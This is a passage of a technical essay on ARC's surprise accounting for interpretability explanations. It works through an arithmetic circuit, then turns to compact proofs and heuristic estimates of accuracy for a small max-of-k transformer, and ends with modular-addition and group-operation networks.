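The post calculates the residual as the average of −log₂ p(C), the surprise of the circuit's actual outputs under the explanation's distribution. It doesn't work through a numerical example for an arithmetic circuit, so the figures below come from a separate calculation for C = a × b.

Without an explanation, a and b each have variance 2, and the estimator models C as a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 4. With the covariance, the model has mean 1 and variance 5. Those are the true mean and variance, although the true distribution of C isn't normal and has a sharp peak at 0. The average squared distance of C from 0 is 6, and from 1 it is 5, so the average surprise per input is

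- ½ log₂(2π × 4) + 6/(2 × 4 × ln 2) = 2.33 + 1.08 = 3.41 bits with no explanation
- ½ log₂(2π × 5) + 5/(2 × 5 × ln 2) = 2.49 + 0.72 = 3.21 bits with the covariance.

The explanation saves 0.20 bits per input.

The post's description length for the two listed pairs is 2 bits, which isn't enough to identify them. The circuit has six wires, which form 15 pairs, so naming one pair takes log₂ 15 = 3.9 bits and naming two takes log₂ 105 = 6.7. Adding 1 bit for each listed pair, relative to an empty list, amounts to using a code designed for lists that contain about a third of all pairs. In a network with thousands of activations, a useful list would contain a tiny fraction of the pairs, so this code would assign far too few bits to explanations.

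The correlation between a and b is ½, and knowing it gives an information gain of −½ log₂(1 − ¼) = 0.21 bits per input when predicting the two values. Mean propagation requires two additions and a multiplication, and the two listed pairs require three more additions.

| Measure | Charge for the explanation | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Description length, 1 bit per listed pair | 2 bits, once | From 11 inputs |
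| Description length, naming one of 15 pairs | 3.9 bits, once | From 20 inputs |
| Description length, naming two of 15 pairs | 6.7 bits, once | From 34 inputs |
| Information gain about a and b | 0.21 bits per input | Never |
| Computational cost | 3 extra additions | No way to convert additions into bits |

So the same correct observation about the same circuit is a good explanation under one measure and a slightly bad one under another.

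### Why information gain never pays

If we count an explanation's bits as information gain, meaning the information gained about the inner wires on each input, the explanation here adds only 0.01 bits per input more than it saves. In general, a correct explanation can at best break even under this count. C depends only on a and b, so a correct model of a and b can't improve the prediction of C by more than it improves the prediction of a and b themselves. This is the data processing inequality. It is guaranteed when we compute the distribution of C exactly from each model, and here it also holds under the normal approximation.

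An explanation can score better by getting the inner wires wrong. The list that produced the right answer contains (z₁, a) and (a, b) but not (z₁, b), so the estimator treats z₁ and b as unrelated, although b contains z₁. Over the three wires z₁, a and b, this model predicts the actual values worse than the model with no covariances, and its information gain is −0.44 bits per input. Adding that to the residual gives a total of 2.77 bits, well below the 3.41 for no explanation. If one averages over the model's own distribution instead of the actual values, the information gain can't be negative, but it is then 1 bit per input, five times the reduction in the residual. At the other extreme, a list of just (z₁, a) and (z₂, a) captures the exact relation a = z₁ + z₂. Its information gain is infinite, although it leaves the estimate for C at 0.

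The forum post doesn't include these calculations, but it already expresses scepticism about information gain, after many failed attempts to connect it to description length. One attempt nearly works. It assumes that all the explanations being compared have the same total length, so each extra bit of explanation saves exactly one bit of error. The difference in length between two explanations then equals the difference in how well they predict the data, which is an information gain. The post notes that the argument depends on this assumption. Surprise accounting is supposed to find out whether the assumption holds, since an explanation is only interesting if it saves more bits than it uses.

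The post shows that the two measures do agree on the Boolean circuit. Noticing the final OR gate raises its probability from ½ to 1, a gain of log₂(1/½) = 1 bit. For each of the seven pairs of AND and OR gates, the pattern reduces four equally likely combinations to two, a gain of log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. ARC had counted the same number of bits in both cases.

This agreement has two sources. The alternatives were equally likely, so each fact was worth exactly the one bit needed to write it down. The facts were also about gates, which stay the same whichever input the circuit receives, so the bits describing an OR gate are counted once but help on all 256 inputs. The covariance list is about wire values, which change with every input, and the post's formula for information gain averages over those values. The post notes that the Boolean explanation concerned gates while the later methods concern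 activations, and suggests explaining a network's weights instead, perhaps with a simplified version that preserves most of the performance. Weights are fixed like gates, so their bits would be counted only once. The post leaves the exact form of these explanations open.

The same trouble appears when the post applies information gain to path patching, which interpretability researchers use to find which paths through a network matter. They rewrite the network so that every path has its own copy of the input, replace some copies with other inputs from the data set, and check whether the result still holds. In the post's version, an explanation sorts the T paths into groups. One group keeps the true input, and the paths in each other group share one replacement. With no explanation, every path gets its own replacement. If the data set has D inputs and the explanation has g groups with replacements,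 the information gain is (T − g) log₂ D. With 8 paths, 1,024 inputs, two paths that keep the true input and six that each get their own replacement, the information gain is 2 × 10 = 20 bits per input, although a yes-or-no answer at even odds has only 1 bit to explain. Doubling the data set would add 2 bits even if the network stayed the same. The post also adds the information gain to the network's average loss, which need not be in bits.

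### Outputs that are real numbers

The Boolean circuit had 256 inputs and its output was TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise was a finite sum calculated from ordinary probabilities. C can be any real number, and the probability that it takes one exact value is zero, so the surprise of that value would be infinite. The figures of 3.41 and 3.21 bits are finite because they are calculated from the height of the probability curve instead of a probability.

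That works for comparing two explanations, but the totals depend on the units. If we record C to three decimal places, each output takes log₂ 1,000 (about 10) more bits to encode under either model. The saving is still 0.20 bits, but it drops from 6% to 1.5% of the surprise that needs explaining. The total also has no natural floor. A perfect explanation of the Boolean circuit left a residual of zero, but here even someone who knew the true distribution of C would be uncertain about each output, because they wouldn't know which input the circuit received.

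A heuristic estimator may also return just a number, such as "the average of C is 0". That estimate is off by 1, but converting the error to bits requires a margin of error. If the estimate is the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, missing by 1 adds 0.7 bits to the surprise of an exact hit. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it adds 72 bits. If the estimator supplies no margin, whoever calculates the surprise must choose one, and that choice can affect the total more than anything in the explanation.

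Some sparse lists don't describe any distribution. Christiano and colleagues give the example of three quantities X, Y and Z with mean 0 and variance 1, where somebody has tracked Cov(X, Y) = Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9 but not Cov(X, Z). Setting Cov(X, Z) to 0 gives (X − 2Y + Z)² an average of −1.2, which is impossible for a square. No normal distribution has these covariances, so the residual surprise and the information gain are both undefined. Setting Cov(X, Z) to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the value that assumes least given the other two, raises the average to 0.42. Christiano and colleagues think this is probably the right guess here, but they don't know an efficient way to make the equivalent guess when the missing entries involve larger groups of quantities.

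The score also depends on how many inputs are counted. The post averages the residual over a sample. With the average, the covariance list in the example never saves as many bits as it adds under description length either, since even the shortest version adds 2 bits and saves only 0.20. ARC summed over inputs for the Boolean circuit, but that isn't possible when there are infinitely many. For a finite sample of N inputs, the sum grows with N, so a large enough N justifies any list that improves the predictions at all. Naming two pairs out of 15 increases the total surprise at N = 10 and reduces it at N = 50. The post lists the sample size among the details still to settle.

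### Where the estimator ends and the explanation begins

These counts include the bits in the explanation but not those in the estimator that uses it. The post shows how easily one can move information from the explanation into the estimator. Sparse covariance propagation takes a list of pairs. An estimator could instead take a single yes-or-no setting, with "no" for mean propagation and "yes" for full covariance propagation. An explanation that had to list every pair would then take 1 bit and give the same estimate. An estimator could also assume that all wires are independent except a and b, in which case our explanation would be empty and take 0 bits.

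The trick gives absurd results on the Boolean circuit. Suppose the estimator has a setting that makes it run the circuit on every input and report the result. Switching it on takes 1 bit and leaves no residual surprise, so the total is 1 bit, compared with 23 for the De Morgan pattern. The post points to a milder version of this in ARC's own figures. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits, but the total doesn't count the work of carrying the correlations through the circuit layer by layer, from −1 to −0.125.

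Under the Alignment Research Center's rule, deduction adds no surprise, so the covariance list may add none. The estimator already has the whole circuit, and the wiring implies that a and b share z₁, so it could have deduced everything in the list. The list only identifies where deduction is worthwhile, which saves computation.

Counting computation therefore seems the natural solution, and the forum post leans towards it for comparing estimators. An addition counts the same whether it belongs to the estimator or the explanation. Every tracked covariance adds to the total, so the switch from mean to covariance propagation, which took 1 bit to specify, is counted with all the computation it adds. Gross and colleagues likewise measure the length of their proofs by the arithmetic needed to check them. The post uses description length and information gain only to choose among explanations for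 one fixed estimator, and its author hopes that information theory will eventually unify the three measures.

An estimator written for one particular circuit can avoid computation altogether. For C = a × b, it could print 1, which takes no arithmetic. The remedy, which Grünwald gives for codes, is to choose the estimator before seeing the circuit. Comparisons between methods also depend on how computation is measured. The post counts passes through a network's layers. By that count, carrying a distribution through ten layers takes 10 passes, and fitting one to 1,000 sampled inputs takes 10,000. But a layer with 1,000 activations has about a million covariances, and updating them all by ordinary matrix multiplication takes roughly as much arithmetic as running 2,000 samples through that layer. Carrying the distribution therefore takes about twice as much arithmetic as sampling, even though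 it takes a thousandth as many passes.

Christiano and colleagues extended their method to track groups of three or more wires and found that the estimates kept improving as the amount of computation increased. Wu (2025), in a Harvard undergraduate thesis, developed a broader family of estimators that follow activations through a neural network in this way and describe its behaviour over a distribution of inputs.

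None of this converts operations into bits, so an operation count can't simply replace the surprise of the explanation in ARC's sum. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) set the goal of outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs, which avoids the conversion. In the example, the six operations of the sparse estimate are enough for two runs of the circuit, ignoring the computation needed to draw the inputs. The average of two runs typically misses the true mean by about 1.6. The sparse estimate is exact, so it beats sampling, and this comparison doesn't require deciding how many bits the list contains.

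## A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

The arithmetic circuit had six wires, and its diagram showed which of them were related. A trained network has thousands of weights that nobody chose, so a researcher has to find the structure before measuring how much it explains. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does both for a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. It scores explanations by turning them into formal proofs. ARC funded the work and published its proposal for surprise accounting alongside it.

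### The task and the network

The network takes four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. Each number is a token, one of the 64 symbols the network accepts. The network has a single layer with one attention head, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different positions in its input. It has none of the other layers that larger transformers use.

It works in four steps:

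1. It looks up a list of 32 numbers (a vector) for each token and adds another vector for the token's position.
2. The attention head gives each of the four tokens a score, which depends on that token and on the last token in the sequence. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.
3. The head adds up what the four tokens contribute, in proportion to their shares.
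4. The network adds the last token's own vector and converts the result into 64 scores, one for each possible answer. The highest score is its answer.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies of the transformer from different random starting points. They trained each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible ones. On average, the copies answer 99.92% of all sequences correctly. The researchers chose sequences of four numbers because that was the longest length for which they could check every input.

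### How the network finds the largest number

The calculation splits into parts that can be written as tables. A 64 × 64 attention table gives the score of each possible token for each possible last token. A 64 × 64 copying table shows how much attending to each token raises or lowers each answer's logit. A third 64 × 64 table gives the last token's direct effect on the logits, bypassing the attention head. Two small tables give the effects of position.

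The scores in the attention table hardly depend on the last token, and they rise by about 1.24 each time the attended number goes up by 1. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so each number gets roughly 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. In the sequence 12, 40, 38, 5, the 40 gets about 92% of the attention and the 38 gets nearly all the rest. Sequences are hardest when other numbers are close to the largest. In 39, 39, 39, 40, the 40 gets only about 53%.

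When the head attends to a number above about 6, the copying table then raises that number's score more than any other's. The exceptions matter only when all four numbers are very small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences. The direct path and the position tables contribute little, and removing the effect of position on attention leaves the accuracy at 99.93%.

So the explanation is just that the network attends to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues judged this explanation by how much of the network's accuracy it allowed them to prove and how much work the proof took.

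### Proofs of the network's accuracy

Each of their theorems states that the network's accuracy over all possible sequences is at least some number b. A proof consists of a calculation on the network's weights and a general argument that, for any weights, the calculation never returns more than the true accuracy. The record of the calculation is much longer than the argument, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The arguments assume exact real numbers, but computers round, and the authors left closing this gap to future work.

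The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence and counts the correct answers. This gives the network's exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, without using any understanding of how the network works. It takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 141 trillion.

The cubic proof uses the five tables and the fact that attention takes a weighted average. The smaller tokens in a sequence can push the network towards a wrong answer, but a mixture of two such tokens does no more harm than the worse one repeated. For example, if the network gets both 12, 12, 40, 38 and 5, 5, 40, 38 right, even with the tokens in the worst order, it also gets 12, 5, 40, 38 right. The full argument is more complicated because replacing a token also changes the shares of attention, but it leaves only sequences with at most three different numbers to check: the largest, the last and one other. The proof is called cubic because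 the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, or 34 million, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.31%. The missing 4.6 points are mostly sequences that the network gets right but the proof cannot count because one of their simplified versions fails.

The other 100 proof strategies avoid checking every combination of three numbers by relying on how quickly attention grows with the size of a number. In the most closely studied copy, a number one below the largest can raise a wrong answer's score by about 13, but a number three below can raise it by only about 1.1. Copying the largest number typically gives the right answer a lead of at least 7. A proof can therefore treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst about what they copy. It counts a sequence as wrong if another number is too close to the largest,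 which applies to about 6.9% of sequences in that copy.

These sub-cubic proofs also have to take the worst case of several parts of the network separately, which can make the guaranteed lead of the right answer much too small. Suppose two parts contribute 9 and 1 to the lead when the largest number is 20, and 1 and 9 when it is 50. The lead is always 10, but adding the minimum of each part gives only 1 + 1 = 2, because it combines the worst case for 50 with the worst case for 20. A proof can reduce this loss by moving one part's average contribution for each value of the largest number into the other part before taking the minimum, which restores the full 10 in this example. In the real network, this change doubles the accuracy that the basic sub-cubic proof can guarantee, from 34.9% to 70.2%, without noticeably changing the proof's length.

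| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average of 151 networks) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without moving averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with errors bounded one matrix at a time | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

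The last column is the paper's measure of how much of the network a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers that still have to be calculated once the proof's assumptions about structure are in place. The brute-force proof treats the network as an arbitrary table with 64 answer scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The five tables of the cubic proof have 12,800 entries, which rounds to 2¹⁴. Across all strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained.

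Even so, across all the proofs, more understanding went with weaker bounds. Within a single type of proof, the relation reversed. Proofs that replace the attention table with its simple main pattern gave better bounds for networks whose tables fit that pattern more closely, even though the proofs were equally long. In one such type, the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound. Gross and colleagues explain the overall trend by compression. A shorter proof has to discard more of the network, which loosens the bound however good the explanation is, unless the network can be compressed without loss.

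### Why small errors become large ones

The attention table has a simple structure, with a main pattern about 620 times as strong as the next, but it was the hardest part of shortening the proofs. The table is the product of four matrices: one for the last token, two inside the attention head and one for the attended token. Computing the full table takes many operations, so a shorter proof splits each matrix into a few main patterns and a remainder. It multiplies the main patterns exactly and must then bound how much the remainders could change the result.

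In the most closely studied copy, the remainders matter very little. Their product changes the difference between two tokens' scores by less than 1.85. Increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 7, so the error is at most about a quarter of that. It is hard to prove this without multiplying the matrices, and the paper describes several attempts.

| How the error is limited | Limit on the error | In steps of 1 between numbers |
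|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four remainders | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out some of them and bound the rest | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply together the greatest stretch of each matrix | about 43 | 6 |
| Bound the differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

The conversion in the last column isn't in the paper. With a limit of 97, a proof can't rule out that the network attends to 27 as much as to 40. A limit of 2,732 is uninformative because the numbers only go up to 63.

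The limits are so loose because they have to allow for the worst alignment. A matrix stretches vectors more in some directions than in others, and multiplying the greatest stretches together assumes that each matrix's largest error points in exactly the direction that the next matrix stretches most. The remainders look like random noise, and in random matrices these directions almost never line up, so most of the error cancels. But a proof has to show that it cancels in these particular matrices, and the only way the authors found to do that was to multiply them out. They call this problem compounding structureless errors, and they suspect that often there is no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up across a network's layers. Gross's seminar slides, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, list unstructured noise as the remaining bottleneck for the whole approach.

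The presumption of independence would help here, because an estimator that treats the remainders as unrelated would predict that the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees for the typical case.

### Proof length, tightness and bits

The Alignment Research Center compares the length of a proof to the surprise of an explanation, and the looseness of the proof's bound to the residual surprise. Proofs and explanations involve the same trade-off. The trivial proof, that the accuracy is at least 0%, is as short as possible but gives the loosest possible bound, while the brute-force proof gives an exact bound but is enormously long. Useful explanations lie between these extremes, and a better explanation gives a tighter bound for the same length.

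Proof length, however, is a number of operations and tightness is a percentage, so they can't be added into one total to minimize. The cubic proof guarantees 25 percentage points more than the sub-cubic one but takes 16 times as many operations, and the method doesn't determine whether the tighter guarantee is worth the extra operations. Gross and colleagues can only draw the frontier of the best available combinations. Surprise accounting would give each combination a single score, and the two extremes would score equally badly, like the empty explanation and the full list of answers in the example of the 1,000 questions.

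Counting operations is also different from measuring surprise. Under ARC's rules, deduction adds no bits, but every multiplication makes a proof longer. The sub-cubic proofs need a table that lists, for each type of sequence, how far below the largest number the other numbers must be. Finding this table with the paper's simple search takes longer than the brute-force proof, but only storing and checking it count towards the proof's length. The table's surprise would instead depend on how many different tables were possible and whether this one follows from facts already counted. Of the paper's measures, the number of unexplained dimensions is closer to ARC's first term, since ARC also describes the surprise of an explanation as its number of free parameters.

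A bound is also a different kind of claim from an estimate. A proof that the network's accuracy is at least 70.2% is valid even though the actual accuracy is 99.92%, and it doesn't imply that the network fails on 30% of inputs. A heuristic explanation must give an estimate, and an error in either direction adds to the total surprise.

### How many bits there are to explain

The paper contains no figures in bits. The following numbers give a sense of scale, but they come from simple arithmetic, not from the paper or ARC's post.

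Without an explanation, each of the 64 possible answers is equally likely, so a correct answer carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits of surprise. Charging for every input separately, as ARC did with the Boolean circuit, gives

64⁴ × 6 ≈ 100 million bits.

The network's weights are much smaller. The token and position vectors, the four matrices of the attention head and the final conversion into answers contain 8,320 weights. At 32 bits each, that makes

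8,320 × 32 ≈ 266,000 bits.

A list of the weights is an explanation with a total surprise of 266,000 bits and no residual, because anyone who has the weights can work out every answer. It is a bad explanation because it only repeats the network, but its surprise is less than 0.3% of the 100 million bits for the answers. The list has less surprise than the answers once there are more than about 44,000 inputs, a small part of what each copy saw in training. A worthwhile explanation therefore has to total less than 266,000 bits, and a total below 100 million shows very little.

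Beating a list of the network's weights is hard because the network makes mistakes. Suppose an explanation correctly estimates that the network is right 99.92% of the time but doesn't identify the sequences it gets wrong. The surprise then averages only 0.0094 bits per input, but it totals about 157,000 bits over all 16.8 million inputs. The explanation itself would have to take fewer than 109,000 bits to beat the list. To do much better than the list, an explanation would have to identify at least some of the roughly 13,000 sequences that the network gets wrong.

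By the same calculation, using a proved bound of 95.31% as a best guess leaves about 1.2 million bits of residual surprise, and using a bound of 70.2% leaves 8.6 million. Both results are far worse than the list of weights, although the proofs behind the bounds are correct and informative.

The cubic proof leaves 12,800 table entries unexplained, more than the 8,320 weights from which they can be calculated. So the proof saves a great deal of computation but doesn't yet reduce the number of facts needed to describe the network. The list of weights may also be too easy a standard to beat, because probably fewer than 32 bits of each weight matter. If small changes to a weight don't change the answers, training didn't have to get its last digits right, and the bits of optimization fall well below 266,000.

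### An estimate in place of a bound

ARC published a heuristic explanation of a network of this kind together with its proposal. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) set out to estimate the accuracy directly, following roughly the same steps as the cubic proof but approximating the errors that the proof has to bound. ARC presents this as an explanation of the same model, but although Wu's network has the same architecture, it takes ten numbers instead of four, and he considers only sequences in which all ten are different. There are about 550 quadrillion of these, too many to check them all. He also measures soft accuracy, the average probability that the network gives to the correct answer, whereas Gross and colleagues count how often the network ranks the correct answer first.

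The estimator handles each possible largest number separately and then averages the 64 results. It follows the same steps as the network, but tracks distributions instead of particular values. It represents each distribution by ten numbers, which are the averages of its tenths from lowest to highest. To combine two quantities, it assumes that they are independent, calculates the result for all 100 pairs, sorts the results and groups them into ten new averages. With one group instead of ten, the method would be the mean propagation of the arithmetic circuit.

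Apart from this grouping, the calculation is exact up to the attention scores, because the tables give the score for each pair of tokens. Wu first assumes independence when calculating the shares of attention. The largest number's share depends on the scores of the nine others, which he treats as independent draws from the same distribution. He assumes independence again for the answers, where he adds up the contributions of the largest number, the other numbers, the direct path and the position as if they were unrelated. None of these assumptions is strictly true. For instance, the nine other numbers must all be different, so a high score for one makes a high score for another slightly less likely.

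The estimate takes about three seconds. For a thoroughly trained network with a soft accuracy of 0.99990, the estimate is 0.99992. The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 91.4% for the ten-number networks of Gross and colleagues, which are right 99.88% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two measures of accuracy differ, but the estimate is clearly much closer to the actual accuracy than the bound is.

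That success is less impressive than it looks, because someone who assumed that a thoroughly trained network is always right would have estimated 1 and missed by only 0.0001. For a harder test, Wu added random noise to every weight to produce 100 networks that make mistakes. His estimates followed the true values but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more groups always lowered the estimate. He was somewhat satisfied with the result. He wasn't worried about having picked a flattering method, because the estimator has few settings and he didn't use its performance to choose among them.

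ARC later judged estimates by whether they beat random sampling, and Wu's estimator does poorly by that standard on the noisy networks. A value between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the average over 400 random inputs typically misses by 2.5 percentage points or less. Wu used 10,000 samples to find the true values. His estimator shows where the accuracy comes from, which sampling can't do, but it gives only an average over all inputs. He wanted a version that could assess a single input, which ARC would need for detecting anomalies, but he did not know what it would look like.

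Wu hadn't counted the bits either. He thought the estimator's total surprise should be at most the logarithm of the number of networks that training could have produced, and he took that logarithm to be roughly the number of parameters. He strongly suspected that his argument exceeded this limit. If the limit is about one bit per parameter, it is around 8,500 bits for his network, and an estimator that uses every weight to 32 bits of precision needs 32 times as many.

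His suggested solution was to predict the distribution of a result before calculating it, and to count only the bits needed to describe the difference between the prediction and the distribution he then used. If the prediction is good, this adds few bits, however many digits the result has. He wasn't sure that this would bring the argument under budget. He also found it hard to separate the explanation from the estimator here. The explanation contains almost no information beyond how to rearrange the algebra, and the estimator does everything else, so counting only the explanation's own bits would make it seem to need almost none. Neither Wu's draft, ARC's post nor the compact proofs paper gives a total in bits for any network that finds a maximum.

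### Can proofs work for larger networks?

ARC concluded from these results that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks, because worst-case errors accumulate. Gross and colleagues consider it an open question whether their method can scale, and think the answer depends largely on whether interpretability itself can. They think their difficulties in writing proofs were difficulties in understanding the network, and that a loose bound shows a gap in that understanding.

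Their results on longer inputs support them. For sequences of 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and still guarantees at least 88.4% accuracy. That is only seven percentage points lower than for sequences of four, although there are 2⁹⁶ times as many possible inputs.

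Even with the attention table multiplied out in full, the basic sub-cubic proof guarantees only 70.2% accuracy, because it takes the worst case of several parts separately and gives up on sequences where other numbers are close to the largest. Simplifying the attention table and the direct path, and limiting the errors one matrix at a time, lowers the guarantee to 28.3%, even though the network has only one layer. A language model has dozens of layers, and nothing in these experiments suggests a way to keep worst-case errors from growing with each of them. The researchers were also unable to shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. They say that none of their proofs led to a qualitatively new insight about the network, since the proofs used what they had already learned by ordinary interpretability methods. They next studied a one-layer network for modular addition that also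 has an MLP layer, which this network lacks.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares ways to judge explanations of neural networks. It rates compact proofs as a promising method because they reward both accuracy and simplicity, and because anyone can apply them to an explanation obtained in some other way. It also notes that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger networks. Jaburi contributed to one of the proofs in the original paper, so this judgement is not entirely independent.

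The comparison of bounds with estimates also leaves out an advantage of proofs. Gross motivates them by asking what it would take to trust a system that finds explanations automatically. A proof answers this well because its bound holds no matter who wrote it or why. A heuristic estimate lacks this protection, since someone can mislead an estimator with valid but one-sided arguments. Replacing worst cases with best guesses removes the compounding errors, but it makes the conclusion depend on how thoroughly and honestly someone has searched for structure.

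## Networks that add numbers modulo a prime: lookup table or rule

The networks that find the largest of four numbers were trained on only a small part of the possible sequences, so they could not have succeeded by memorising. Other networks can, and for those the Alignment Research Center accepts a lookup table as the explanation if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. Modular addition is a good test of this standard because small networks can either memorise the answers or learn a rule.

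Modular addition is addition on a clock face with p hours instead of 12. When p = 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 37. There are 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add.

### The price of the table

The totals in this part are simple arithmetic and don't come from ARC or from any of the papers below. Without an explanation, each correct answer had a 1 in 113 chance and carries log₂ 113 = 6.82 bits. All the pairs together carry

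12,769 × 6.82 ≈ 87,000 bits.

Writing out the whole table also takes 87,000 bits and leaves no residual surprise.

Suppose first that someone fills the table with random numbers and trains a network until it reproduces them all. A random table almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, so by ARC's standard the table is a good enough explanation.

Now suppose the table contains the true sums. A one-line rule generates it by adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more. Like the one-line replacement for the Boolean circuit, this rule summarises the answers without explaining the network. A better explanation has to show how the weights implement the rule, and its score has to include the surprise of every coincidence in the weights that it relies on.

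There is good reason to expect a rule. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers on only 20% of the sums for p = 113. Those 2,554 answers carry about 17,400 bits. Networks trained with suitable regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights simple, also learned to add the other 10,215 pairs correctly. If the networks had got those right by luck, the answers would carry another 69,700 bits.

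A network of this size has about 225,000 weights. Listing them at 32 bits each takes 7.2 million bits, about 80 times as many as the lookup table. By contrast, the list of weights was far shorter than the list of answers for the network that finds the largest of four numbers.

### How a network adds on several circles

A network can switch from memory to rule very late in training. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the discovery. A researcher went on holiday, left a small network training long after it had memorised its examples, and came back to find it accurate on sums that were not in its training data. Researchers call this grokking, and have since worked out most of what such networks learn.

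The network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock. It uses a handful of circles, and on each one the numbers go round at a different speed, or frequency. With frequency 12 and p = 59, each step from one number to the next covers 12/59 of a full turn. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and the circle takes care of the modulus because a full turn changes nothing. To read out the result, the network gives every possible answer c a score of

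cos(k(a + b − c))

where k is the frequency times 2π/p. The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct sum.

One circle would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would barely win. For p = 59, it would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.994, whichever frequency the network uses, because a different frequency only changes which wrong answer comes second. Several circles widen the lead, since a wrong answer that lies close to the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies in detail a network that uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. If all four count equally, the correct answer scores 4 and the best wrong one 1.89, so the lead grows from 0.006 to 2.1 (calculated from the formula, not taken from the paper).

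The hard step is adding the angles. Attention in this network is fixed, so it averages the positions of a and b on each circle. The average lies in the direction halfway between them, at an angle of k(a + b)/2, but the answer depends on twice that angle. The MLP layer, a row of 512 neurons, doubles the angle. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

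Earlier researchers had established that the layer doubles the angle by running it on every input, which is itself a kind of lookup table. Yip and colleagues found out how it does so. Each neuron works mainly on one circle and has its own angle φ there. It responds to points that lie in its direction, and it adds to the scores a wave whose angle is 2φ. Adding up many neurons approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one rectangle, and the area has an exact formula:

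∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs once round the circle. The right-hand side is the score the network needs.

The method works poorly when a and b lie on opposite sides of a circle, because their average falls near the centre and that circle contributes almost nothing. Yip and colleagues found that nearly every neuron also carries a weaker wave at twice its main frequency, which adds to the correct answer's score in exactly these cases. A formula that includes the weakness accounts for 86% of the variation in the network's scores, and one without it accounts for 98%. An explanation based only on the main frequencies would therefore give noticeably wrong scores.

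### Bounding the adding layer without running it

Yip and colleagues turned this account into a compact proof. Running the MLP layer on all 3,481 pairs for p = 59 takes about 228 million operations (3,481 × 512 × 128). They aimed for a check whose length grows only in proportion to the number of weights, which would take about 69,000 operations by the same estimate.

The proof sorts the neurons by angle and turns their weights into the widths of rectangles. The curve's slope is always between -2 and 2, which limits how much each rectangle's area can differ from the true area under the curve. This limit is the same for every a, b and c, so one pass over the neurons covers all inputs. The proof then adds an allowance for neurons whose output angle isn't exactly twice their input angle. The proof applies to the part of ReLU that bends, and the other part is linear and easy to compress separately.

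| Frequency | Actual error | Proved limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The errors are relative to the average size of the quantity the layer computes, and a limit of 1 or more would be uninformative. All four limits are below 1, but they are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. Yip and colleagues attribute this difference to their incomplete understanding of the sum. Where the rectangles overlap in one place and leave a gap next to it, the errors partly cancel, and the researchers knew no quick way to calculate by how much.

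The paper also reports on 150 more networks trained from other starting points, all of which add every pair correctly. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron has the same main frequency in its input and its output. These 100 have 358 combinations of network and frequency, and in 295 of those combinations the actual errors are all below 0.1. For the 295, the median limit on the error is 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive limit. The account therefore fits most of the networks, but far from all. The limits also apply to only one layer's error, and the paper doesn't derive a guaranteed accuracy for the whole network from them.

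### Rearranging five objects

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did obtain guaranteed accuracies. (Wilson Wu, the first author, is not the Gabriel Wu who wrote the heuristic estimator for networks that find a maximum.) Their networks learn to combine rearrangements. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another has the same result as a single one of the 120. These rearrangements form what mathematicians call a group. Addition modulo p also gives a group, but the order of the two numbers makes no difference there, while the order of two rearrangements usually does.

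The task has 120² = 14,400 pairs. By the same arithmetic as before, it takes 6.91 bits to specify each correct answer and about 99,000 bits to specify all of them.

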